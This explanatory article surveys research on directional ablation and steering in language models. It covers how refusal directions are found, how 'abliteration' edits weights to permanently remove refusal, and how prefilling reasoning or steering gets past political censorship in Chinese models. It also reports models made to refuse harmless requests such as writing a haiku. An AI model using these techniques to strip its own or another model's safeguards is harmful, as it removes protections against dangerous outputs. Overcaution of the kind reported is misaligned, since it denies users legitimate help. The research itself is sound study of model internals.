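# Directional ablation of political censorship and other trained behaviors in language models

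## Activation directions and what it means to ablate one

Directional ablation changes a language model's behavior by removing one direction from its activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers first used it to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. They have since tried it on other trained behaviors, especially political censorship in models from Chinese companies.

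*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared the original version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with one from which an outside developer had removed a single direction associated with refusal. Ko asked both about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, in English and in two Chinese scripts, and collected 27 answers from each. The original refused in 23 of them (in English with the sentence "I cannot provide information on this topic"), and none of its answers mentioned that the army had fired on civilians. The edited version never refused. In the Traditional Chinese version of a yes-or-no test, the original was as likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians as that it had not, while the edited version clearly favored the true statement.

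The edited model answered, but it kept some of the Chinese government's vocabulary for 1989, so its answers were not neutral. Ko, who did not make the edit, confirmed that only the declared blocks of weights differed between the versions, but did not recompute the values of those weights. Ko also pointed out that ordinary retraining of the same blocks would pass the same check.

### Training, open weights and the residual stream

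Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives the model most of its factual knowledge. In post-training, they train it further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions, keeps to a certain manner and declines some requests. Chinese developers face an extra constraint at this stage because regulation requires public AI services in China to "adhere to the core socialist values".

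Post-training can leave a model with information that it rarely expresses. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models frequently gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but occasionally answered correctly. A model that had learned nothing about these subjects could not give correct answers with any consistency.

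Ablation requires access to a model's internal activations. Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), run the model, and read and change its activations while it runs. Outsiders can't do this with a model offered only through a website, because they see only the text it produces.

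Current chat models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer then reads it and adds two updates: one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small network that processes each token separately. Leaving out some technical details, one layer does this:

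h ← h + Attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Layers pass information to each other by adding to this one vector, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space. The dot product h·v measures how far the activation h extends along v. Many researchers suspect that models represent properties such as sentiment, language or harmfulness as directions, so that h·v tracks how strongly the property is present. If they are right, they should be able to find the direction for a property and edit it.

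### Finding a direction

The usual method for finding a direction is difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations for each set at some layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives the unit vector v. Features that vary in the same way within both sets tend to cancel, leaving the average difference between the sets.

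*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the study that began this line of work, used this method to find a direction for harm refusal, which means declining a request because it is dangerous or illegal. The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The subtraction gave one candidate direction for each layer at each of several token positions at the end of the prompt. They chose among the candidates by testing them on separate prompts. A good candidate stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed little.

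The prompts used to find a direction limit what it can represent. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for a political direction by contrasting 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with 24 matched prompts on other subjects. Because the two sets differ in topic, this contrast would yield a direction even in a model that answered all 48 prompts. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, contrasted prompts that a model refused with prompts that it answered, but the refused prompts were also the politically sensitive ones, so topic and refusal still varied together. A label such as "the refusal direction" or "the political direction" is therefore a hypothesis about which difference between the two prompt sets the direction represents.

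### Removing a direction and pushing past zero

The part of h that lies along v is (h·v)v. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that part:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Some papers add a strength, a:

h' = h − a(h·v)v

Suppose the activation h has two entries instead of thousands, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). Then h·v = 3, and applying the formula with strength a changes only the first entry, from 3 to 3 − 3a.

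| Strength a | Result h' | Effect on the component along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | none |
| 1 | (0, 4) | removes it: ablation |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | reverses it at its original size |
| 8 | (−21, 4) | reverses it and makes it seven times as large |

Only a = 1 deletes the component along the direction. At a = 8 the model receives a strong signal in the opposite direction, one that its own computation might never produce. Papers call both operations "ablation". Arditi and colleagues use the formula without a strength. Frank uses the scaled version and tried strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 on the model Qwen3-8B, all of which reverse the component's sign. Most refusals persisted at 2, none remained at 8, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. In a smaller follow-up, 2 was enough at four of the six layers tested, though the strength was chosen using only two prompts.

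The two operations support different conclusions. If a behavior stops at a = 1, the model was relying on information along v. If it stops only under a large push, the experiment shows that v can influence the behavior. This is a weaker result, because a model may respond to a strong artificial signal along a direction it hardly uses otherwise.

Large pushes also weaken the other information in the residual stream, because transformer layers rescale the stream to a standard size before processing it. In the toy example, the subtraction leaves the second entry at 4, but after rescaling to length 1, that entry falls from 0.8 in the original vector to about 0.19 at a = 8. If a model gives wrong or garbled answers under such a push, v may have carried factual knowledge, or the push may just have shrunk everything else.

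The effect of ablation also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, so no later layer could restore it. Ablating at only one layer lets later layers write the component back, which may be part of why single-layer experiments need higher strengths.

*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) directly compares removing a direction with pushing activations along it. The method first removes the component along a direction, then adds a chosen multiple of that direction. A coefficient of zero is therefore ablation, while a negative coefficient also pushes activations the opposite way. Cyberey and Evans studied a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked "What happened in China on June 4, 1989?", the model skipped the reasoning and declined to answer.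 With a coefficient of −1.6 along a direction associated with skipping the reasoning, it reasoned at length and described the protests and the use of force against them, though it wrongly said the protests began that day.

This result comes from steering, although it resembles the opening case. With the coefficient at zero, the same model was on average about equally likely to start reasoning or skip it. Cyberey and Evans saw a similar pattern for harm refusal in ordinary chat models, where the probability of refusal was around one half when the coefficient was near zero and fell as it became more negative. In these experiments, removing the direction left the models with no strong tendency either way, and a nonzero coefficient then shifted them toward one behavior.

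Ablation sets h·v to 0, but the activations of neutral prompts may average some other value along v. Cyberey and Evans measure the component from a neutral reference point, as does one variant in García-Ferrero and colleagues. If neutral prompts in the toy example averaged 1 along v, this correction would take (3, 4) to (1, 4). Plain ablation gives (0, 4), which is slightly past neutral.

The simplest form of activation steering adds the same multiple of v to every activation, so h' = h + cv. This shifts an activation with no component along v as far as any other, whereas ablation leaves it unchanged. *Refusal Steering* and *How Alignment Routes* (2026) both apply additive steering to political censorship. In *How Alignment Routes*, refusals on Tiananmen prompts fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the shift grew. This shows that shifting activations along the direction affects refusal, but not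 whether removing their existing component along it would have been enough to stop the refusals.

An ablation can also be permanent. For each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit

W' = W − vvᵀW

prevents the matrix from writing anything along v, and Arditi and colleagues show that doing this to all such matrices is equivalent to ablating at every layer while the model runs. Hobbyists call the edit "abliteration" and share the resulting models, and many studies test these ready-made models instead of making their own.

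However, a shared model may differ from the original by more than the formula. The abliterated models that Casademunt and colleagues tested had also gone through light fine-tuning to repair damage. In the edited Qwen model of the opening case, 89 of the 144 changed blocks of weights had a higher numerical precision than before. In the second pair of models in Ko's study, rounding undid about half of the edit in one group of matrices. A result from a shared model is therefore good evidence about that model but somewhat weaker evidence about the direction.

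### From harm refusal to other trained behaviors

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction whose ablation sharply reduced refusals on a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

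The edited models mostly kept their other abilities. The largest model in each of the five families stayed within 1.5 points of its original score on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. All five lost more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The edited models also still seemed able to follow instructions. Llama-2 models complied with far fewer harmful requests when their standing instructions told them to avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models were obeying those instructions even though the trained refusal was gone.

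This is a surprisingly simple mechanism for a behavior like refusal, which varies widely in its wording and in what triggers it. It raises the question of whether other trained behaviors also each depend on one direction that an experimenter can remove without affecting the rest of the model. An edit is specific to the extent that it leaves the rest of the model unaffected, and a drop in the target behavior is not enough to establish specificity.

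Ablation could have different effects on the different behaviors researchers have examined. In political refusal, a model declines to answer because the topic is restricted. If it has the relevant knowledge, removing the refusal may be enough to bring that knowledge out. In abstention, a model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Removing abstention cannot supply the missing fact, so the model will probably confabulate, giving a fluent answer with invented content.

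Other behaviors shape what an answer contains. A model with a political slant gives the state-approved account of events, and a sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. It is not obvious what either model would say without the behavior. A model that no longer refuses can simply answer, but a model that no longer gives the slanted account needs other content, which has to come from whatever else it learned. Sycophancy also depends on the user, since the same sentence can be flattery in one conversation and a correct statement in another, so it is less clear in advance that a single direction could cover all its instances.

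Self-identification is who the model presents itself as. Post-training teaches a chat model to speak as an AI assistant, often with a name and a developer, and many of its other behaviors, including refusal, may depend on this role.

A single reply can involve more than one of these behaviors. Ko asked two versions of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence. One was the original, and the other had been edited to remove its refusal direction. Eight of the 12 answers stated only that the speaker was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers, and both versions gave this reply. It identifies the model, but it also avoids a political question. Because the edit was incomplete, the result does not rule out a link to refusal, but it fits Ko's reading that the sentence is a separately learned template.

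## The forms political censorship takes in model output

A model can withhold political information without refusing to answer. Studies of Chinese models describe at least five forms of political censorship: explicit refusal, deflection, slant, omission and thought suppression. An edit that stops one form may leave the others in place.

### Five forms of censorship

An explicit refusal is the easiest form of censorship to recognize. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The model apologized, declined, and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant.

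A model deflects when it changes the subject without refusing. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, gives an example in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). It asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, how Australia views the current international order. The answer began with Australia's commitment to peace, but most of it was about China's foreign policy and the leadership of the Communist Party.

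Models can deflect much more often in one language than in another. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese models for help with lawful political activities, such as organizing a petition. Deflections and heavily qualified answers made up 23% of the replies in Chinese and 2% of those in English, so counting only refusals would miss more of the censorship in Chinese than in English.

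A slanted answer stays on the subject but adopts the state-approved account. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification was certain. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a standard, positive statement about China in 97.3% of these cases and explicitly refused in 2.7%. An edit that affected only explicit refusals would leave most of these replies unchanged.

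Slant is also harder to detect than refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine models that answer questions about images. One slanted answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers. Human raters agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal (0.97, where 1 is full agreement) but much less on slant (0.39). This affects comparisons over time, because refusals fell and slant rose across the four generations of Qwen models in the study.

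A model can censor by omission, leaving out facts that an accurate answer would include. In Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), a Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. It wrote instead that the government manages the internet according to law.

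In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for omissions by comparing R1's written reasoning with its final answers. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. For 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the name of the topic and the answer contained none. These are extreme cases, closer to deflection than to the loss of a detail. The method also cannot detect a fact that the reasoning omits.

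Researchers need to compare responses across models or topics before they can attribute an omission to political censorship. In the image study, about 85% of all responses left out or misstated at least one expected fact, and the two non-Chinese models did so more often than the seven Chinese ones.

Thought suppression occurs in reasoning models, which write their reasoning between two tags. On a sensitive prompt, the model closes the reasoning section immediately and gives a refusal or a slanted answer. This does not happen on every political prompt; in Qiu and colleagues' test, R1 wrote reasoning that mentioned the topic whenever the service returned a reply.

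### Restrictions in the weights and filters in the service

Ablation can only change restrictions that arise in the model's own computation. A company that hosts a model can add others, such as a filter that screens prompts and replies or hidden instructions placed before the user's question. Someone who downloads the weights does not get these additions.

DeepSeek's service rejected four of Qiu and colleagues' prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for eight others. Such errors come from the software around the model. Pan and Xu found that a service can also remove a whole conversation. Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, responded to some prompts by suggesting a change of topic, and the conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

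Running a downloaded model on one's own machine removes the company's filters. Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still censors its answers in this setting, so at least part of the restriction is in its weights. Access through a third party is a weaker test of whether censorship is in the weights. CEIAS used OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, and warns that these hosts may add instructions or run modified versions of the models.

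Developers need little training data to make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a small number of censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers, the model censored its responses to 95.5% of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores stayed close to those of a model trained without the censored answers. With ten, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence.

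The training also made the model censor more answers on Chinese political topics other than Taiwan and skip its reasoning more often on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics. The censorship in this experiment was therefore not very specific, even when the researchers had just installed it.

### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They extended older duties to control online content, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces these duties to a 2017 cybersecurity law and regulations from 2020.

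As Pan and Xu explain, Article 4 of the Measures prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, handles both. Providers that break the rules face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

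Technical standards define a test for these duties. According to CEIAS, a provider must prepare 2,000 questions covering several kinds of risk, including political content. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, by refusing or answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

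Refusals and approved answers both count as acceptable, so the test gives developers no reason to rely on refusals alone. Companies can also comply at several points, and the Measures call for both content screening and model retraining. Pan and Xu cite official reports from a 2025 enforcement campaign in which one company stopped using questionable data sources while others improved their filters. A rule therefore does not show that a particular model has the corresponding restriction in its weights.

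### Refusals and inaccurate answers in nine models

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (three GPT models, Llama 2 and an uncensored version of Llama 2), using answers collected in 2023 and 2025. Their 145 questions about Chinese politics came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they obtained fewer from Ernie Bot.

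When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that lacked the key components of a correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. BaiChuan refused most often but had one of the lowest inaccuracy rates among the Chinese models, about 8%.

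The inaccurate answers followed three patterns. Some left out the key information, as in the Great Firewall example. Others disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. The rest contained invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

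An invented answer is difficult to interpret because the developer may have trained the model to avoid the truth, or the model may never have learned it. Chinese censorship removes information from the web pages that developers use as training data, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that some inaccurate answers may come from the resulting gaps.

Pan and Xu suggest that regulation is an important cause of the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against a general difference in technical quality or caution as the explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect, refused least, but its academic origins might explain this equally well. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and covers a limited set of models at particular times, so it does not establish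 that regulation caused the refusals.

### Refusal and skipped reasoning as two vectors

Cyberey and Evans looked for the internal signals behind two forms of censorship, explicit refusal and thought suppression. They began with harm refusal in eight ordinary chat models. For each prompt x, they sampled several short continuations s and gave each a value f(s) between −1 (full compliance) and 1 (full refusal), based on phrases such as "Sure" or "I cannot". They then weighted these values by the probability of each continuation:

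refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

Cyberey and Evans put prompts with clearly positive scores in one group and prompts with clearly negative scores in another. They averaged the activations in each group, measured relative to the average for the uncertain prompts, and gave more weight to prompts with stronger scores. They then scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted one from the other to get the refusal-compliance vector. This is a variant of difference in means that groups prompts by the model's behavior instead of their topic, although most refused prompts were still harmful.

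Steering along the vector with a coefficient of −1 reduced the average probability of refusal on a set of 100 harmful requests from 0.66–0.97, depending on the model, to 0.02–0.16. With a coefficient of +1, the models refused many harmless requests. For example, one Llama 2 model refused to write a haiku, saying it could not promote violence or hate.

Cyberey and Evans then studied political prompts and three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training smaller Qwen models on R1's output. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

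| Model size | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Sensitive | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 7 billion | Sensitive | 32% | 75% | 31% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 23% | 5% | 4% |
| 32 billion | Sensitive | 44% | 75% | 42% |
| 32 billion | Harmful | 26% | 3% | 3% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most 3% of harmless prompts. On sensitive prompts, they skipped it almost every time they refused. They also skipped it without refusing on 33% to 44% of sensitive prompts, depending on the model, and those answers often followed the government's position. For example, when asked how to propose direct elections through a constitutional amendment, the 7-billion-parameter model praised China's existing political system.

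The form of censorship also varied with the subject. Refusals with skipped reasoning were most common for Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution, the Tiananmen protests and criticism of Chinese leaders. Skipped reasoning without a refusal was most common for Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, where the model has an official position to repeat.

Cyberey and Evans conclude that the developer seems to have given political topics priority over safety risks. The refusal figures alone are weak evidence for this, because they depend on phrase matching. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested phrase matching on 50 harmful prompts and found that it caught only 36% of the refusals by a similar DeepSeek model. Political refusals often use a fixed sentence that is easy to match, so the method may undercount refusals of harmful prompts in particular. The figures for skipped reasoning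 do not have this problem.

### Steering the decision to reason

A single token usually reveals whether one of these models will reason. After the tag that opens the reasoning section, the model normally produces one line break and starts writing. When it is about to skip the reasoning, it produces a double line break, which is a different token, and then closes the section. Cyberey and Evans defined a thought-suppression score as the difference between the two probabilities:

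score = P(double line break) − P(single line break)

A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and a score of −1 means it is certain to reason. The researchers computed a vector as before, but weighted the activations by this score. The component of a prompt's activation along the vector closely tracked the score and was highest on average for sensitive prompts.

They tested steering along this vector only in the 7-billion-parameter model, where negative coefficients made reasoning more likely and positive ones made it less likely. These averages cover about 2,200 prompts but measure only whether the model would begin to reason.

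The evidence that steering releases suppressed knowledge is mostly examples. With a steering coefficient of −1, the model gave reasons why the Tiananmen massacre is a taboo subject in China, including government control of media and education. When asked for arguments for Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model rejected the idea. At −0.5 it reasoned, but its answer still presented Taiwan as part of China. At −1.5 it argued for independence, after wrongly reasoning that Taiwan had gained recognition as an independent nation in 1971. Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the United Nations that year.

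Restoring the reasoning also did not always end the refusal. When steered at −1.5 and asked for code words to get criticism of Xi Jinping past censors, the model reasoned about the request and then declined it. At −2.5 it no longer refused, but it gave general advice about subtle humor and recommended against focusing on code words. Cyberey and Evans did not measure how often the steered answers were complete or correct.

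Naseh and colleagues provide evidence on a larger scale, from the full R1 model and without changing its activations. When they supplied the first words of the reasoning section, R1 produced both reasoning and an answer for 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts it had previously censored. This supports the idea that skipping the reasoning helps to produce the censored answers. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the researchers only compared these answers with those of R1-1776, a version of R1 that Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, preferred the original R1's answers on factual grounds 58% of the time, which does not show how many were correct.

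Naseh and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's distilled models, and their results seem to conflict with those of Cyberey and Evans. Naseh and colleagues found censorship on at most 0.3% of their prompts, even though all of these prompts had triggered it in R1. The choice of prompts may partly explain the conflict. Most of Cyberey and Evans's sensitive prompts came from a public collection, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of the prompts in the version that Naseh and colleagues examined. Some of the refusals that Cyberey and Evans found may therefore have been refusals of harmful requests. This explains thought suppression less well, because openly harmful prompts rarely caused it.

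How a test begins the model's reply could matter more. DeepSeek recommends starting each reply with the opening `<think>` tag and a line break, which makes the model reason. Cyberey and Evans supplied only the tag and let the model generate the next token. A test that followed DeepSeek's advice would find much less thought suppression in the same weights.

### When written reasoning strengthens a refusal

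Written reasoning can also make a refusal harder to remove. Yang, Meier and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from a DeepSeek model, using 100 harmful requests that it refused. They found a refusal direction by difference in means and steered against it while varying how they treated the reasoning.

| Reasoning available to the model | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
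|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning, unchanged | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New reasoning, copied from the steered run | No | 48% |

The 39% figure applies only when the model has to answer after its original, unsteered reasoning, and it comes from the layer where steering worked best. That reasoning favored refusal, so steering had to overcome it. Steering worked better when the reasoning was removed, and better still when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning reversed almost half of the refusals even when steering was turned off for the answer.

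The refusal thus depended on both the activations and the text the model had already written. An experimenter who edits activations only while the model writes its answer could underestimate how much a direction matters, because earlier reasoning can bring the refusal back. But the study covers only one model and did not test which parts of the reasoning affected the refusal.

All 100 requests were harmful and none was chosen for its political content, so the percentages may not apply to political refusal. Reasoning also seems to play a different role in the two cases. The model's original reasoning supported its refusal of harmful requests, whereas DeepSeek models often refused political prompts without reasoning, and getting them to reason usually produced an answer.

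### Whether safety and censorship are different things

Researchers disagree about how to separate political censorship from safety training. Cyberey and Evans hold that both are meant to prevent outputs the developer does not want, and that whether a restriction is safety or censorship depends on the observer's values. They use "censorship" for both without implying a judgment.

Others look for a distinction that does not depend on the observer's values. Pan and Xu define censorship by its source, as restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but nobody can identify the source of a restriction from a model's output alone. Naseh and colleagues instead compare models, and call a restriction "global" if other leading models share it and "local" if it is specific to one model or developer. Their definition is easy to apply, but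 a political restriction would become global if enough developers adopted it.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, treat a refusal as censorship when the prompt's political sensitivity causes it. They tried to isolate such refusals by removing political content, either from the wording of the prompt or from the model's internal representation of it. Their criteria are not entirely consistent. They say that a drop in refusals after the removal suggests censorship, because the political content must have caused the earlier refusals, but they also count any refusal that remains after rewording as censorship. If a model stopped refusing altogether once the prompts were reworded, the first criterion would suggest censorship and the second would find none.

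Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by writing requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changing only the names of the cities and the government. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in a fictional place. The requested activity was the same, so its danger cannot easily explain the difference. Four American models also refused requests set in China more often, but the gap was smaller. They refused 23% of those requests and almost none of the others.

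This experiment distinguishes political refusal from harm refusal by their triggers, but the two could still share an internal mechanism. A model might recognize danger and political sensitivity separately and then use the same process to decline. In that case, Cyberey and Evans would be right that the difference lies in how people judge the restriction, at least for the step that produces the refusal. In their data, skipped reasoning is much more common on political prompts, which suggests the processes are not identical. They did not test whether the refusal-compliance vector derived from harmful requests also controls political refusals, so their results leave open whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

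## What evidence would show that a behavior is narrowly represented

A behavior is narrowly represented if it depends on a small part of the model's internal activity, in the simplest case one direction, and that part has little effect on other behaviors. Five separate tests can help show whether this is true, and a direction can pass some and fail others.

| Test | Result that would support a narrow representation |
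|---|---|
| Reading | The component along the direction shows whether the behavior, or its trigger, is present |
| Removal | Ablating the direction stops the behavior |
| Addition | Adding the direction produces the behavior where it would not normally occur |
| Specificity | Other behaviors and abilities stay the same |
| Generality | The results hold on topics and prompts that played no part in finding the direction |

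In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) combined the removal and addition tests and counted a success only if the text stayed coherent. They tested a small Llama model and a small Qwen model. For harm refusal, a single direction passed both tests. They then looked for directions behind another kind of refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. Ablating five directions at once left the Llama model refusing and made much of the Qwen model's text incoherent. Two kinds of refusal that read alike can therefore differ in how narrowly a model represents them, so finding that harm refusal is narrowly represented is only weak evidence that political refusal is too.

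Claims that a behavior is narrow often rest on a shorter argument:

1. Researchers found a direction for the behavior.
2. Ablating the direction stopped the behavior.
3. Little else changed.
4. The behavior is therefore narrowly represented.

Each premise can be false even when an experiment seems to support it. The argument also depends on the result holding for prompts outside the experiment.

### Whether the direction represents the behavior

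Difference in means produces a direction from almost any two sets of prompts. Frank obtained one from eight prompts with gender stereotypes and eight neutral prompts, but ablating it did not change the model's behavior. A useful check, from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is to compute the difference for each pair of prompts and take its cosine similarity with the average difference. If these similarities are low, the average describes few of the pairs.

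Probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, have a similar problem. Frank trained linear probes on nine open-weight models from five developers, using the 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls. The sensitive prompts covered six topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong. The probes classified all 48 prompts correctly at every layer Frank examined. But probes that separated food from technology, or geography from music, also scored 100%. Probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels did the same at nearly all layers of Qwen3-8B.

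A straight line can divide any three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space of that size a linear classifier can generally do the same for up to 4,097 points, so it can fit any labels on only 48 prompts.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a correction for this. They trained a second probe on random labels and defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

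selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For Frank's original probes, this difference is 100% − 100% = 0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a low value does not show whether the probe found the intended property or an irrelevant feature.

Frank's better test was to train each probe on five of the political topics and test it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about chance (50%). The activations therefore contain something that the sensitive topics share and the controls lack.

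It is less clear what the probes detect. The two sets differ in topic, so a probe could succeed by recognizing China or the Chinese Communist Party, even if the model had no representation of sensitivity. The accuracies also come from each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but 78.8% when averaged over a range of middle and late layers fixed in advance. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the figures were 99.0% and 83.3%.

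Adding the direction is a stronger test than reading it, but the direction may represent the form of an answer rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found directions for multiple-choice questions about social norms, where the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". When they changed the meanings of all three letters, adding a direction still favored the old letter, with about two thirds of the original effect, and moved the model slightly away from the intended meaning. On questions about everyday moral judgments, the directions mostly followed the meaning. A direction found from refusals might likewise represent a stock opening such as "I cannot", so researchers should also test it on refusals with different wording.

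### Whether ablation removed the behavior

Ablation can stop a model from refusing a topic by removing the topic from its activations, while the policy of refusing that topic remains. After Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. If the model no longer represents the question as one about Tiananmen, nothing triggers the refusal. Researchers cannot distinguish this from the loss of the policy by the refusal rate alone, so they have to read the answers.

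Ablation can also leave copies of the information behind. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a model stores a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. Whether the model's behavior changes depends on which entry its later layers use.

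Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. In one network, the old probe was 98.7% accurate before the ablation, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate after it. Jiang then kept removing directions until new probes did no better than chance or the experiment reached a fixed limit.

On the bit task and a similar task with permutations, ablating one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance performance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. An ablation that has little effect is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use a property.

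Even when an ablation shows that a network relies on a direction, the same information may be represented elsewhere. On a third task, about nested brackets, ablating one direction reduced one type of network's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the property perfectly. In a chat model, refusals could return on prompts where later layers use a surviving copy of the information. Jiang's networks are far simpler than chat models, so the result shows that information can survive ablation but not how often it does.

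*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of redundancy in chat models. It identifies several directions for harm refusal in the same model. Ablating any one of them reduced refusals but barely changed how strongly the activations expressed the difference-in-means direction. Ablating one direction can therefore interrupt a behavior even when other directions also support it.

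The effect of the same edit also varies between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one direction ended harm refusal on a separate test set in an OLMo model and a Qwen model, but only reduced it from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. The edit changed only one layer's weights, so the Llama model's other layers may have continued to write the direction, or the model may also have used other directions.

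### Whether the effect is specific

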